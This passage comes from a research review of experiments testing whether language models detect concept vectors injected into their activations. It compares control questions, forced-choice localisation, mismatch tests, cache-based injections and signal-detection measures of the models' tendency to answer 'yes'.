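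Under the same injection, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found that Gemma named the injected concept 31.3% of the time when asked about injected thoughts, but 3.3% of the time when asked for the first word that came to mind. Ordinary steering therefore explains little of Gemma's success at naming concepts. The other four models that could follow the first-word prompt named the concept less often when asked about injected thoughts than when asked for the first word. Gemma's result doesn't rule out Shiller's worry that a model may be going along with the framing, because such a model would also name the concept more often when the prompt asks for an injected thought. Testing for this requires questions that keep the framing but make the claim false.

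### A ladder of controls

Lederman and Mahowald wrote several such questions and tested them on Qwen3-235B. These questions and the ones about unrelated facts can be roughly ordered from least to most similar to the detection question.

| Question | Example | Rate of "yes" under injection |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated fact | Is Australia larger than Asia? | 0.0%, over all layers and strengths |
| Absurd claim, same framing | Is Donald Trump injecting thoughts into a cow's mind? | 16.3% at layer 30, strength 6 |
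| False claim about the model, same framing | Do you have hands you can feel right now? | 29% at layer 30, strength 6 |
| Same claim about another model | Do you believe a thought was injected into this model? | As high as on the detection question at many layers |
| Detection question | Do you detect an injected thought? | 53.9% at layer 30, averaged over strengths |

The absurd prompt keeps the interpretability researcher and the model's "Ok", but says that Trump will inject thoughts into a cow, still on 50% of trials. The model has to say whether he is doing it now and what the thoughts are about. In the prompts that make false claims about the model, the researcher says he can switch on the sensation of having hands, the sensation of touch, visual images, or a view of the user's face. Lederman and Mahowald tested these claims with all 821 concepts, at layers 20 to 30 and the higher strengths.

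Without an injection, Qwen always answered "no" about the cow. Under injection it said "yes" 16% of the time, far more often than on plain factual questions. The hands question shows the role of the framing more clearly. Qwen said "yes" to it 29% of the time, but only 0.4% of the time when asked directly whether it has a physical form. The 0.4% averages over many settings, including some where injections do little, so the contrast is somewhat smaller than it looks. A weaker default "no" inside the story could also explain part of it. But a bias specific to the framing is a better explanation than a general push toward "yes", which should have raised the yes-no ratio on the direct questions in the logit lens readings and mostly didn't.

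Lederman and Mahowald think detection still explains some of the results, because the detection question drew a higher rate of yes answers than any of the false claims at the same layers. They put detection at 30–60%, compared with a peak of 12–16% for the claim about the cow. With up to 821 replies per setting, chance can't account for a gap that large.

Different starting points could explain the gap between 54% and 16%, though, since these rates are only 1.8 logits apart. If Qwen's default "no" was 1.8 logits firmer about the cow than about injected thoughts, one framing-specific push would produce both rates without any detection. (This assumes all the concept vectors push equally hard. If they vary a lot, the difference in defaults would have to be larger.) A difference of 1.8 logits would not be surprising. In Sridharan's experiment, Qwen-32B was 6.5 logits firmer about plain facts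 than about injected thoughts, and it is presumably easier to deny that Donald Trump is in telepathic contact with a cow than something the researcher says he can do. A single unperturbed run of each prompt would measure the two defaults.

The same problem affects an argument from plausibility. Lederman and Mahowald note that Qwen is more willing to affirm an injected thought, which an experimenter really can produce, than an impossible bodily experience. They see this as consistent with some genuine access to its internal states. A general push toward "yes" would produce the same pattern, because the model leans less strongly toward "no" when a claim is more plausible, so a smaller push is enough to change its answer.

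The cow prompt also leaves out the sentences in which the researcher claims access to the model's internals and the power to inject patterns into its mind, although the paper describes the scaffolding as exactly the same as the original's. If those sentences make Qwen suggestible under injection, the cow question underestimates the bias. The hands prompt keeps a version of them, which might be one reason its rate is higher.

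### Another model's injected thought

The control closest to the detection question concerns the same event in a different model. Lederman and Mahowald showed Qwen and Llama 3.1 405B a transcript of the original set-up, introduced as a conversation between a researcher and another AI model, and asked whether a thought had been injected into that model. The transcript does not reveal the answer. They injected the concept into the model reading the transcript, starting just before the words "Trial 1". At many layers, the models attributed an injection to the other model about as often as to themselves, and at some strengths more often. At early layers, they attributed one to the other model much less often than to themselves.

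The first version of the paper, titled *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection*, relied on that difference at the early layers. If the models were only drawing conclusions from the prompt, they should have said "yes" equally often about themselves and about another model. They said it more often about themselves, so Lederman and Mahowald concluded that the models had direct access to their own states.

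Lederman and Mahowald later found a problem with the comparison. The first-person prompt was a short live exchange, while the third-person prompt was a long transcript. So they wrote long first-person versions that presented the same transcript as a conversation between a researcher and "yourself". One asked whether the researcher had injected a thought, another whether the model believed he had, and a third whether it detected one now, based on its "current internals". In Qwen, all three brought detection at the early layers down to about the third-person level. The gap might therefore have come from prompt length rather than the change of person, and they withdrew their first interpretation.

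Length may not be the only factor either. The long prompts also quote the exchange and put it all in a single turn, and each change could make an injection less effective. Padding the live prompt with irrelevant text would test length alone.

Lederman and Mahowald also tried the reverse, a short prompt about another model. It addresses "you, Qwen" and a second participant called Chat, says that the researcher will inject thoughts into Chat, and asks Qwen whether it detects an injected thought in Chat. Qwen said "yes" far more often than with the long transcript, but in many cases still significantly less often than when the short prompt asked about Qwen itself. This smaller gap is the best remaining evidence that it matters whose thoughts the question is about. The evidence is not very strong, because it comes from one model at one injection strength, and the prompt gives Chat a nonstandard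 role in the conversation format that may have confused Qwen. Lederman and Mahowald are now less confident of direct access than they were.

The correction also raises a doubt about the later experiments and controls. These concentrated on layers and strengths where third-person reports were low, which were treated as the settings with the least bias. But if the reports were low because the transcript was long, those settings may be no less biased than the others.

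### Biased answer or misplaced detection?

When Qwen says that the other model received an injected thought, the obvious explanation is bias, because Qwen has no evidence about that model. Lederman and Mahowald interpret the high third-person rates this way. But the "yes" could also come from a real detection, if Qwen registered something odd in its own activations while reading about an injection and mistakenly attributed it to the conversation in front of it.

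Their theory makes such a mistake rather likely. They argue that detection is content-agnostic, meaning that the model detects something unusual without identifying it. That would explain why Qwen so often guesses "apple" whatever the concept. If the signal is too crude to identify the concept, it may not reveal the concept's location either.

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues added concept vectors made from pictures at the positions where Gemma processes the image. With a gray image, Gemma reported seeing the concept in nearly half of trials and reported an injection in at most 2%. In one case, it described pizzas in a photograph of a zebra. Steering alone could make Gemma write about pizza, which weakens this as evidence of misplaced detection. Still, the results show that a model can attribute an injected concept to the wrong source even when the prompt states that injected thoughts are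 separate from the image.

The first version of the Qwen and Llama study contains another result that a simple bias can't explain. Lederman and Mahowald changed the transcript so that the other model replied with the concept word, for example "Blood.", instead of "Ok". Without an injection, Qwen judged 58% of the time that the other model had received a thought, and Llama did so 29% of the time, which is a sensible inference from such a strange reply. Injecting the concept into Qwen lowered its rate, to 34% at one layer. A push toward "yes" would have raised the rate, and loss of confidence alone would not have taken it below 50%. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the injection made "Blood." look like a normal thing to say. If so, an injection can change how the model reads the text that the control question asks about.

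Near and far controls therefore err in opposite directions. As before, *b* is the general push toward "yes". Let *f* be the additional push inside the framing, *a* the effect of real detection on the detection question, and *m* the part of that effect that spills over onto the near control. If all three questions have the same default and the model's confidence is intact, the shifts are

detection question: b + f + a
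unrelated fact: b
near control: b + f + m

Subtracting the shift on the unrelated fact leaves *a* + *f*, which overstates detection (*a*) by the framing-specific bias (*f*). Subtracting the shift on the near control leaves *a* − *m*, which understates detection by the spillover (*m*). If neither *f* nor *m* is negative, the true value lies between these two estimates.

A good control for measuring bias shares the detection question's framing but gives the model no reason to answer "yes" if it has detected something odd in itself, so the closest control isn't the best one. The cow question comes nearer to this than the question about the other model, because a strange state in Qwen is little reason to answer "yes" to a question about Trump. A better version would restore the missing sentences about access to the model's internals and use a claim to which Qwen answers "no" about as firmly as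 it does to the claim of an injected thought. Matching the firmness matters because answers to even the merely confusing questions that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked sometimes shifted more than answers to the detection question.

### Telling an injection from a change to the text

Even if the controls rule out every kind of bias, so that a "yes" does reflect something in the model's state, it may not reflect the injection specifically. In Lindsey's design, "my activations were changed" and "something here is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so the number of correct answers doesn't reveal which one the model is reporting.

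Shashwat Singh, Tal Linzen and Shauli Ravfogel address this in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, first published in May 2026, by adding a third kind of trial. This "gaslight" condition changes the input text but not the activations. The prompt opens with lines about one of 32 concepts, such as "You are obsessed with sushi" or "Sushi is life", and then describes the injection experiment as usual.

Singh and colleagues first gave the models only two options, an injected thought or none. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern on ordinary trials, and Gemma-3-27B mostly did. Llama and Qwen also classed gaslight trials as injections. Those trials contain no injection, so an injection can't have biased the answers. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be responding to anything irregular in the text or the activations.

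But the gaslight text also includes an instruction to bring up sushi in every response, and under the two-option prompt the model is supposed to name a concept only if it reports an injected thought. It may claim an injection just because that is the easiest way to follow the sushi instruction.

The second test removes this problem by adding "prompt manipulation" as an answer, which also lets the model name the concept. None of the three models reliably told the two kinds of intervention apart. Llama performed near chance and chose "thought injection" disproportionately often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Because the answers were numbers, a lean toward the word "yes" did not directly affect the results, but a preference for one of the options clearly did.

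This is good evidence that these models' reports don't specifically track changes to their activations, but weaker evidence about how they detect injections. A model doesn't need introspection to recognize a gaslight trial, because the manipulation is written at the top of the prompt. A model that still gets these trials wrong may not be following the three-way task. The injection's location may also have made the task harder. In the paper's first version, Llama detected injections best when the vector was added at layer 2 of 80, so early that the injection is similar to changing the words of the prompt.

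Singh and colleagues also now draw a weaker conclusion when a model fails to distinguish the two interventions. In the first version of their paper, they called the ability to do so a minimal requirement for second-order processing, in which a model represents its own states as well as using them. In the revised version, they no longer equate that ability with second-order processing, because a system could monitor the content of its states without knowing where that content came from.

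Success would not prove that a model monitors itself, either. They give the example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. This rule could detect injections reliably without affecting answers about cows or hands, so it would pass every control. Gemma doesn't seem to respond to size alone, at least when the vector is injected while it writes its answer. In the experiment by Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues, random vectors as large as the concept vectors produced no reports of an injection in 150 trials.

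## Can the test be arranged so that a lean toward yes does not help?

Control questions let experimenters measure a lean toward yes and subtract it. Experimenters can also ask about the injection in a way that gives a "yes" no advantage. In a forced choice, for example, they tell the model that one of several sentences contains an injected thought and ask which one, so the only possible answers are numbers.

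### Finding the injected sentence

Godet proposed this kind of test in *Introspection via localization* (2025). His prompt listed five short sentences, such as "The dog barks loudly", and he began the model's reply with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. It is located in SENTENCE", so the next token had to be a number. He added a concept vector to the tokens of only one sentence, then repeated the run with the same vector on each of the other four.

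Hahami and colleagues used ten sentences with Llama 3.1 8B. If an injection had only general effects, adding the same *b* to the logit of every number or multiplying all the logits by the same *k*, the same number would have the highest logit wherever the vector was. Over ten runs, with the vector in a different sentence each time, that answer would be right exactly once, the 10% expected from chance. Accuracy above 10% therefore requires an effect that depends on the vector's location.

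Llama did much better, picking the right sentence 88% of the time at best, when the vector was added at layer 2 of 32 with a strength of 5. Its accuracy reached 65% at layer 4 and was at chance or below from layer 11 on. Godet found above-chance accuracy in models from about a billion parameters upward, and 98% in Gemma 3 27B with the vector added at the 18th of 62 layers, though from only 50 predictions. The Llama model that Hahami and colleagues tested here is the same one whose yes-or-no answers shifted equally on detection and control questions, so a model's activations can evidently contain usable information about an injection that does not show in its yes-or-no answers.

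In a second test, the same vector was injected into two sentences at different strengths, and Llama was asked which injection was stronger. The strengths were then swapped and the question repeated. Llama scored up to 83% with strengths of 3 and 7 at layer 3, where chance is 50%. It averaged 47% when the injection was at layer 15 or later. The swap stops a preference for one position from raising the score. If Llama normally favours "1" by 2 logits and compression halves that lead, its answer moves toward "2" in both runs, which counts as right in only one of them.

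The 83%, however, measures how often the model's preference shifted in the right direction, not how often its top answer was correct. Hahami and colleagues subtracted the model's normal preference between "1" and "2" before scoring. For example, a model might normally favour "1" by 2 logits. If that lead rises to 3 and then falls to 1 when the strengths are swapped, both trials are scored as correct, although the top answer is "1" both times. The localisation test has no such adjustment, so its 88% is based on the answers the model would give.

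The model fails when the injection is at a late layer because too few layers remain for later tokens to take in information from the altered sentence. The vector is added only to that sentence's tokens, so it can affect the answer only if later tokens take in this information in the layers above the injection. Hahami and colleagues used the logit lens to follow the provisional answer in a five-sentence version with the injection at layer 2. That answer was right 28% of the time at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20. Late injections may still be detectable in Lindsey's test, where the vector stays on while the model replies.

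### Does the sentence merely attract attention?

Llama could have found the right sentence without monitoring anything. A model uses attention to take in information from earlier tokens, and each layer has several attention heads that do this separately. Hahami and colleagues measured how an injection at layer 2 changed the attention from the last token to each of five sentences. In all 32 heads of the next layer, attention rose most for the injected sentence. A model that simply gives the number of the sentence it attends to most would pass the test, and it would also pass the strength comparison if a stronger vector attracts more attention.

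One check keeps the injection and changes the question. If the injected sentence merely attracts attention, the model should choose it often for any question about the list. When Godet asked "Which sentence do you prefer?", the model chose the injected sentence no more often than chance. A reader who tried several questions on Qwen 2.5 14B got a similar result. Chance was 20%, and the model picked the injected sentence 89% of the time when asked about an injected thought but 5% when asked for its preference, so attraction alone doesn't explain the results.

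But the same reader also asked which sentence was the most abstract, and the model picked the injected one 90% of the time. Asked which was the most concrete, it picked the injected one 1% of the time. Godet's vectors came from pairs running from specific to general, such as "dog" and "animal", so they probably made the sentence seem more abstract to the model. Godet took this as support for introspection, arguing that an injected thought might well seem abstract or stand out. But the injection may simply change what the sentence means to the model, which then picks the odd one out using ordinary language processing.

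Another reader's results favour the less generous interpretation. When one sentence had typos and nothing was injected, Qwen named that sentence as the one with the injected thought every time. Capital letters had the same effect 92% of the time. When one sentence had typos and another had the injection, Qwen chose the one with typos 94% of the time and the one with the injection 6%. Warning it that one sentence might be a decoy made almost no difference. Singh and colleagues found the same confusion between altered text and altered activations in *Can LLMs Introspect?* The model still has information about the injection's location, but it seems to be answering "which sentence is strange?" rather than "which sentence has the injected thought?"

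*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) tries to exclude that reading by stating in its prompt that sentences may be altered "not in their words, but in the model's internal processing of them". The paper also leaves the sentence's number unperturbed, so the vector can't mark the answer directly. Clearer wording is worthwhile, but the decoy warning helped little, so the new wording needs its own test with visibly odd sentences.

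A more basic limit of forced choice is that it presupposes an injection, so it can't show that a model would notice one without being told. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) therefore adds "none" as a possible answer and includes trials without an injection. Naming any location then amounts to a "yes", so a lean toward yes can affect the answers again, but its effect is easy to measure. Suppose there are ten possible locations and the injection only makes the model less likely to answer "none". If the model has no preference among the locations, wrong ones should outnumber right ones nine to one. Any surplus of right answers beyond that ratio can't come from a lean toward claiming an injection. The experimenters kept the 300 concepts that were easiest to locate in a calibration run, so their accuracy figures will be higher than for concepts chosen at random.

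### Asking about "oceans" while injecting "masquerades"

Sridharan's mismatch test, in *Introspection or entropy?*, keeps the yes-or-no format but makes the right answer depend on the concept. The prompt says that the researcher may have injected a thought about the word "oceans" and asks whether the model detected one about oceans. In some runs the injected vector really is "oceans". In others it is one of the five concepts whose vectors are least similar, such as "masquerades". The score, called the mismatch gap, is

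mismatch gap = shift toward "yes" with "oceans" injected − shift toward "yes" with "masquerades" injected

Both runs use the same question, so they have the same default answer. If the two vectors push toward "yes" and compress about equally, both effects cancel between the two runs. Pairing each of 50 concepts with five others should average out most of the differences between vectors.

None of the 14 open models had a statistically significant gap. In most of them, about as many concepts had a negative gap as a positive one. Sridharan concludes that these models don't form a representation of what was injected. The models do react to the injection, but a "yes" to a question about oceans doesn't indicate whether the injected concept was oceans.

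We would expect this result if injection just made the models lean toward yes or lose confidence, but also if a model detected an anomaly and couldn't tell what it was. The prompt mentions "oceans" as a concept the researcher may have injected and mentions no other, so "yes" is a sensible answer for such a model even when the vector is "masquerades". The test is good at finding knowledge of the content, but a null result doesn't show whether the model detected anything.

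The null result may also miss detection that occurs only at some layers or in other models. Sridharan tested seven layers and five strengths, and the count of positive concepts suggests that the results for each concept were averaged into one figure. If a model could recognise concepts at only one of the seven layers, averaging would shrink the gap to a seventh of its size at that layer. A breakdown by layer would show whether this happened. Commenters on *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* also pointed out that the sample contains no Claude model, and that only someone at Anthropic could run the test on one.

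A prompt naming two candidates would be more informative. If the researcher asks which of two topics the thought is about, oceans or masquerades, a model without access to the content has to guess. Neither a lean toward yes nor a crude sense that something is wrong will help it choose.

### Noticing something without knowing what

If detection is content-agnostic, as Lederman and Mahowald argue in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, the model must get the concept's name from steering or guesswork. Its wrong guesses should then be words it tends to produce anyway, and most of Qwen3-235B's are. "Apple" makes up 74.8% of them, and "dog" comes second with 6%. Without any injection, Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97% when told "Name a word".

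The account fits Llama 3.1 405B less well, because the model gives "apple" a probability of only 0.01% on that prompt, yet "apple" is still its most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. In both models the wrong guesses tend to be common, concrete and pleasant words, and this remains true for Qwen when "apple" is left out.

Lederman and Mahowald also say that the wrong guesses are unrelated in meaning to the injected concept, but this is largely a result of how they graded the guesses. They told the grading model to be very lenient and to count anything in the same "semantic neighborhood" as correct, so "hamburger" would pass for "food". A guess was wrong only if it had no clear connection with the concept. The better evidence is that both models named the right concept much less often than they claimed a detection, even with such lenient grading.

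Two further experiments separate detection from naming. One replaced the model's initial "Ok" with the concept word, such as "Bread", before asking the detection question. Without injection, neither model gave false alarms in response to this odd reply. Under injection, the word raised Qwen's rate of correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and its rate of detection by up to 11.4. The other experiment measured when the model's guess appeared in its reply. Qwen's wrong guesses came after about 12 words. Its correct ones came after about 15 words when the injection was at layer 20, and after about 43 when it was at layer 35. The claim of detection was often clear from the first token, well before the model named the right concept.

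Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found an even wider gap in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images as well as text. The model reported 61% of concept injections and gave no false alarms, but it named the concept in only 3.3% of trials. When they asked it for a word without mentioning injected thoughts, steering alone made it name the concept 8.7% of the time.

This evidence shows that a "yes" doesn't depend on knowing the concept, but not that the "yes" comes from detection. If an injection merely pushed a model toward "yes", the model would also give that answer early, then default to "apple", and name the right concept only once steering had time to work. The case for detection still rests on the control questions, which have the difficulties already described. Content-agnostic detection mainly explains why a model could fail the mismatch test and still be detecting something.

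### Taking the vector away before the question

In Lindsey's experiment, the vector is still in the activations when the model chooses its first word. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues avoided this by using the model's key-value cache. For every token, each layer computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, and the cache stores them so that the model doesn't have to process the whole conversation again for each new token. When the model processes a later token, each layer compares that token's activations with the stored keys to determine how much attention to pay to each earlier token, then combines the values in proportion.

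Pearson-Vogel and colleagues added the concept vector at layers 21 to 42 of the 64 in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while the model processed the first exchange of a conversation. They then removed the vector and asked their question. The altered keys and values remained in the cache, so the concept could reach the answer only through attention to the earlier tokens. The text of the first exchange was fixed in advance and contained no clue.

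This rules out a vector directly raising the logit of "yes", and normalisation at the answer shrinking the model's lead. It doesn't rule out every lean toward yes, because the altered values can still carry a push toward "yes" to later tokens, so the researchers still needed controls for their yes-or-no results. They also asked the model to identify the concept, a test in which a lean toward "yes" would not help at all.

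They injected one of nine concepts (cats, bread, love, fear, death, truth, creativity, programming and music), then asked the model to choose a number from a list of all nine plus "no injection". They shuffled the list between runs. Steering toward "death" makes the word "death" more likely, but there is no reason for it to make the digit 5 more likely. A lean toward "yes" does not affect the choice, and compression does not change how the model ranks the numbers.

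To score the answers, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues left out the "no injection" option and calculated mutual information, which measures how much the answer reveals about the injected concept:

mutual information = H(answer) − H(answer given the concept)

H is entropy in bits. The first term measures how varied the answers are overall, and the second measures how varied they are when the concept is held fixed. If the answers did not depend on the concept, the two terms would be equal and the result would be zero. With nine equally common concepts, the maximum is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits.

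The highest score among the 24 prompts was 1.66 bits, a little more than a model would get by sorting the concepts into three equal groups without error (log₂ 3 = 1.58). It was read with the logit lens at layer 62, just before the information drops in the final layers. All 24 prompts gave at least 0.52 bits at that layer. The prompt that produced the 39.9% detection rate gave 1.05 bits.

These scores don't measure how often the model was right. If it always answered "bread" for cats and "cats" for bread, and got the rest right, it would still score the full 3.17 bits. With the 1.05-bit prompt, the probabilities of the correct answers average about 30%, compared with 11% for guessing. The model almost always identified programming and truth, but it also favoured "programming" about 36% of the time when the concept was something else, perhaps because that is a coding model's default guess,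 like "apple". It hardly ever identified cats or bread.

#### A trace without recognition

Lederman and Mahowald object that the result shows only that the effects of steering persist. If a trace of "death" remains in the cache, the model may give the number of the entry "death" because it seems the most fitting item on the list. It could do this without recognising that anything had been injected, just as a person who recently watched a film about sharks might pick "shark" from a list of animals.

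Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this. They argue that the numbered list rules out a simple tendency to say the concept word, but not a lingering representation that later processing uses. They also note that mutual information was highest with a prompt under which yes-or-no detection was at chance. Across the 24 prompts, better identification went with better detection (correlation 0.68), but in two larger models the correlation was weak and not significant. Identification and detection may therefore depend on different processes.

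To test the objection, the experimenter could keep the same injection in the cache and the same list, but replace the question about injection with a neutral request to pick any item. If the model's choices revealed as much about the concept as before, there would be no need to assume recognition. If they revealed much less, its answers to the question about injection must depend on more than a lingering association.

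#### Does it matter when the steering stops?

In the comments on *Introspection or entropy?*, a reader asked whether its results conflicted with Vogel's earlier report of introspection in a small model. Sridharan replied that the newer study covered 14 models instead of one and measured logits instead of probabilities. Vogel answered that the experiments were different because Sridharan's code kept the vector active at every later token, including the reply. Vogel blames the noise this adds for the models' uncertainty. It also means that a model may name the concept correctly only because the vector is steering its reply.

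Lederman and Mahowald's shortened injection, which stopped at the end of the user's turn, falls between the two designs.

| Experiment | Vector active during the question | Vector active during the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sridharan | Yes | Yes |
| Lederman and Mahowald, shortened injection | Yes | No |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | No | No |

Stopping the injection early hardly changed how often Qwen3-235B claimed a detection. Lederman and Mahowald found no significant difference at four of the layers they tested and mostly small differences at the others. So noise during the answer does not make this model say "yes", though noise while it reads the question still could. Sridharan's mostly smaller models may react differently. Running the same 14 models with the vector removed before the question would show how much of their uncertainty comes from the timing of the injection.

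Vogel is right that Sridharan's design can't separate naming from steering. Sridharan attributes correct names to concept leakage, in which the active vector supplies the word after the model has said "yes". Lederman and Mahowald's results support this for injections at layers 50 to 90, where Qwen mentioned the concept much less often when the steering stopped early. They found no significant drop at layers 20 to 40, which include the layer with the most detections. There, at least, the model doesn't need an active vector to name the concept and must be using something already in the cache.

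But Vogel also claimed that, without active steering, only introspection could plausibly explain correct identification. That was too strong, because a lingering trace could plausibly explain it too. In a later paper, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues claim only that the model's answers carry information about whether a concept was injected and which one.

### Random vectors of the same length

Experimenters can also change the vector and keep the question the same. If any disturbance of a certain size produces a "yes", a random vector should do so as often as a concept vector of the same length. It usually doesn't. Random vectors hardly changed the answers in Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiment, and Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B reported only 9% of random injections, against 61% of concept injections.

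These results count against the idea that size alone is responsible, but they are only weak evidence against a push toward "yes". In a space with many dimensions, a random vector is almost at right angles to any given direction. With *n* dimensions, the typical overlap (the cosine of the angle between them) is about 1/√*n*. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions, so a random vector typically overlaps with a "yes" direction by about 1/64, or 1.6%. A concept vector of the same size with an overlap of 20% would push toward "yes" about 13 times as hard. Random vectors would then have little effect on the answers even if every "yes" under concept injection came from such a push.

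Random vectors may also disrupt the model less than concept vectors do. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) points out that perturbations of equal length are not necessarily equally damaging. Later layers respond strongly to directions that carry meaning, but may respond little to one that doesn't. A stricter control would lengthen the random vector until it disturbs the model's answers on unrelated text as much as the concept vector does.

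Lindsey partly did this by lengthening the random vectors until Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injection in 9 of 100 trials. Claude reported none in 100 trials without an injection, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. The 9% rate is not directly comparable to the 20% for concept vectors at strength 2, because those successes required Claude to name the right concept, and a random vector has no concept to name. When Claude reported a random or reversed vector, the words it named, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", had no apparent pattern. Lindsey suspects that Claude made the words up, but says it may still have genuinely detected the injection. Lederman and Mahowald later proposed something similar for Qwen and Llama.

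Random vectors would be especially informative in the localisation test, where Godet expected them to work about as well as concept vectors but had not tried them systematically. A random vector is unlikely to make a sentence more abstract, so if models could still find the sentence that contained it, the change in meaning would be a much less convincing explanation of their success. The sentence might still look strange, though, and models might find it for that reason.

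## Do training and prompting improve detection or only the willingness to say yes?

Researchers have tried to make models report injections more often by rewording the prompt, editing the model or training it further. If a model then says "yes" more often on injected trials, it may be better at telling them from ordinary ones (a higher sensitivity, *d′*), or it may need less evidence before saying "yes" (a lower criterion, *c*). Checking whether false alarms also rose can help distinguish the two, but percentages are misleading when false alarms start near zero, as this made-up example shows.

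| | Gap without injection | Gap with injection | False alarms | Hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | −8 | −4 | 0.03% | 1.8% |
| New prompt, looser criterion | −4 | 0 | 1.8% | 50% |
| New prompt, better sensitivity | −8 | 0 | 0.03% | 50% |

The looser criterion adds 4 logits to the yes-no difference on every trial, but the injection still moves that difference by only 4. Hits nevertheless rise by 48 percentage points and false alarms by less than 2, which looks like a large gain in detection. With 50 uninjected trials, an experimenter would still have a 40% chance of seeing no false alarms. A better comparison is how far the injection moves the logit difference before and after the new prompt or training. A larger shift could still come from a stronger push toward "yes" on any question, so the experimenter also needs to ask control questions under the same injection, using the new prompt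 or the retrained model.

### A document about introspection

In the best-known success with prompting, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Coder-32B a document that explains how a model's later computation can draw on its earlier states and includes the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The document raised the hit rate ("yes" under injection) from 0.3% to 39.9% and the false-alarm rate from 0.2% to 0.8%. Without injection, it raised the logit gap between "yes" and "no" by 1.4, a shift that alone would have raised the hit rate only to about 1.2%. The effect of injection on that gap grew from about 0.4 logits to 4.4, and *d′* grew from about 0.1 to 2.1, so the document mostly increased sensitivity. It also increased how much information the model's numbered choices carried about the injected concept, from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, which a lean toward "yes" could not do.

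This was one of 24 prompts, each pairing one of four descriptions of the intervention with one of five documents or none. Each prompt was scored by balanced accuracy, which is 50% plus half the difference between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues describe a range from 50.1%, with the plain description and no document, to 84%, but they also report scores as low as 42% when the plain description came with a document. A score below 50% means injection made "yes" less likely.

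The 42% presumably belongs to the poetic document, since injection lowered the rate of "yes" there from 47%. If so, the rate under injection was about 31%. The document opens with "What rises from the blur deserves your trust" and then praises whatever stands out. It raised the uninjected gap by about 6 logits, more than the introspection document and the injection combined. A few paragraphs of encouragement can therefore change the criterion substantially without improving detection.

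In one of the four descriptions, the researcher falsely claims to have fine-tuned the model's weights toward a concept and asks whether the model detects the fine-tuning. The model had received only the usual injection. With the introspection document, the false description scored 84%, compared with 70% for the true one. The injection therefore raised the rate of "yes" answers by 68 percentage points when the claim was false and by 39 when it was true. The model may have detected that some concept was unusually prominent and answered as if the researcher's explanation were true. Or the injection may simply have made it more suggestible. In either case, the document did not teach Qwen to recognise the injection as a change to its activations.

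The highest scores without a document came from a vaguer question, "Does some concept seem particularly salient to you right now?" Scores on this question were 68% without a document and 72–84% with one, and the highest score came with a document of meaningless filler. A model influenced by an injected concept can answer this question correctly without recognizing that someone injected it, so the high scores are weak evidence that the model can detect an intervention.

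The introspection document also works differently in other models. In Llama-3.3-70B, it caused almost constant false alarms and cut balanced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. In Qwen2.5-72B, any of the five documents raised accuracy with the plain description from 55% to between 79% and 94%, including the filler and an upbeat text about growing vegetables on a balcony. So the document's content seems to matter in one model, while almost any extra text improves accuracy in the larger Qwen.

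Other attempts to help the model have backfired. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* includes a prompt with hints about what an injection is like, such as a word "on the tip of your tongue". This prompt produced more false alarms and fewer hits than the original in both Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-235B. Changing the trial number can also cause false alarms. Macar and colleagues found none with trials numbered 1 to 10, but calling the trial "Trial 30" reliably made Gemma report a thought about apples. A false-alarm rate of zero with one prompt may therefore not hold with another.

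### Announcing how often injections happen

In the usual prompt, the researcher tells the model that 50% of trials include an injection. An ideal observer would use this share to set its criterion for saying yes. If the stated share is *p*, the observer starts with log-odds of ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) in favour of an injection and then adds the evidence from the trial. Raising *p* from 50% to 80% therefore adds ln 4, or 1.39 logits, on every trial. Suppose the log-odds at 50% are −6 without an injection and −1 with one. False alarms would rise from 0.2% to 1.0% and hits from 27% to 60%, even though the observer would be no better at detecting injections.

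In November 2026, Laubrock tested sentences of this kind in the study where models judged whether a person or an AI had written German texts. The prompt told the models that AI had written either 20% or 80% of the texts. The higher figure moved the criterion toward "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the models gave nearly every text the same answer with either figure, so the criterion couldn't visibly move. Sensitivity changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction. In the 14 comparisons where the answers had room to vary, the criterion moved reliably every time, while sensitivity did so only three times. A stated base rate therefore mostly affects the criterion, but it sometimes changes sensitivity too.

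The size of the effect depended on training. Going from 20% to 80% should move an ideal observer by ln 16, or 2.77 logits. Models with only pretraining moved by 0.18 to 1.40 logits, whereas five of the six post-trained models moved by 3.67 to 10.93. Part of the increase comes from post-trained models giving more extreme scores overall. Wording also mattered, as the shift in post-trained Gemma 3 4B fell from 10.65 to 5.61 logits when the sentence named the human share first.

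Judging authorship is a different task from reporting an injection, so these figures may not carry over. But if post-trained models overreact to a stated rate in both tasks, raising that rate from 50% to 80% could increase hits considerably. Experiments that state different rates would then not be comparable, even with the same model and injections.

There is less evidence from injection experiments. Macar and colleagues tried a sceptical prompt that gave the injection rate as 20%, when it was 50%, and included an instruction to be conservative. Both models still reported injections at moderate rates without false alarms. But the prompt combined a low stated rate with an instruction to be conservative, so their effects can't be separated. False alarms were also already at zero with the original prompt, so a stricter criterion could only reduce hits.

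Qwen2.5-Coder-32B evidently doesn't treat such statements as an ideal observer would. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tell the model that injections occur on half the trials, then add to the plain description that a concept "has been injected into this message and the next". A model that took this literally would always say "yes", but without a document, Qwen said "yes" only 0.2% of the time.

### Where the firm "no" comes from

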